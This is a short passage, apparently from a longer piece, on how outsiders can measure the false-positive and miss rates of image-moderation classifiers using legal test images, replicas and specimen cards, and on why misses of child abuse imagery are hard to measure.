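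Outsiders can also measure false positives by themselves. Photographs of swimwear, clarinets and bags of crisps are legal to own, as are medical images of consenting adults, and anyone with access to a classifier can submit them. To measure missed weapons and forgeries, outsiders can film replica guns with the owner's permission or photograph specimen cards made for testing, although both differ from real guns and documents.

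It is hard to measure how often a classifier misses child abuse images, because pictures of adults are a poor substitute for them. Separately testing age estimation on ordinary photographs would still not show how well the classifier judges nudity and age together.
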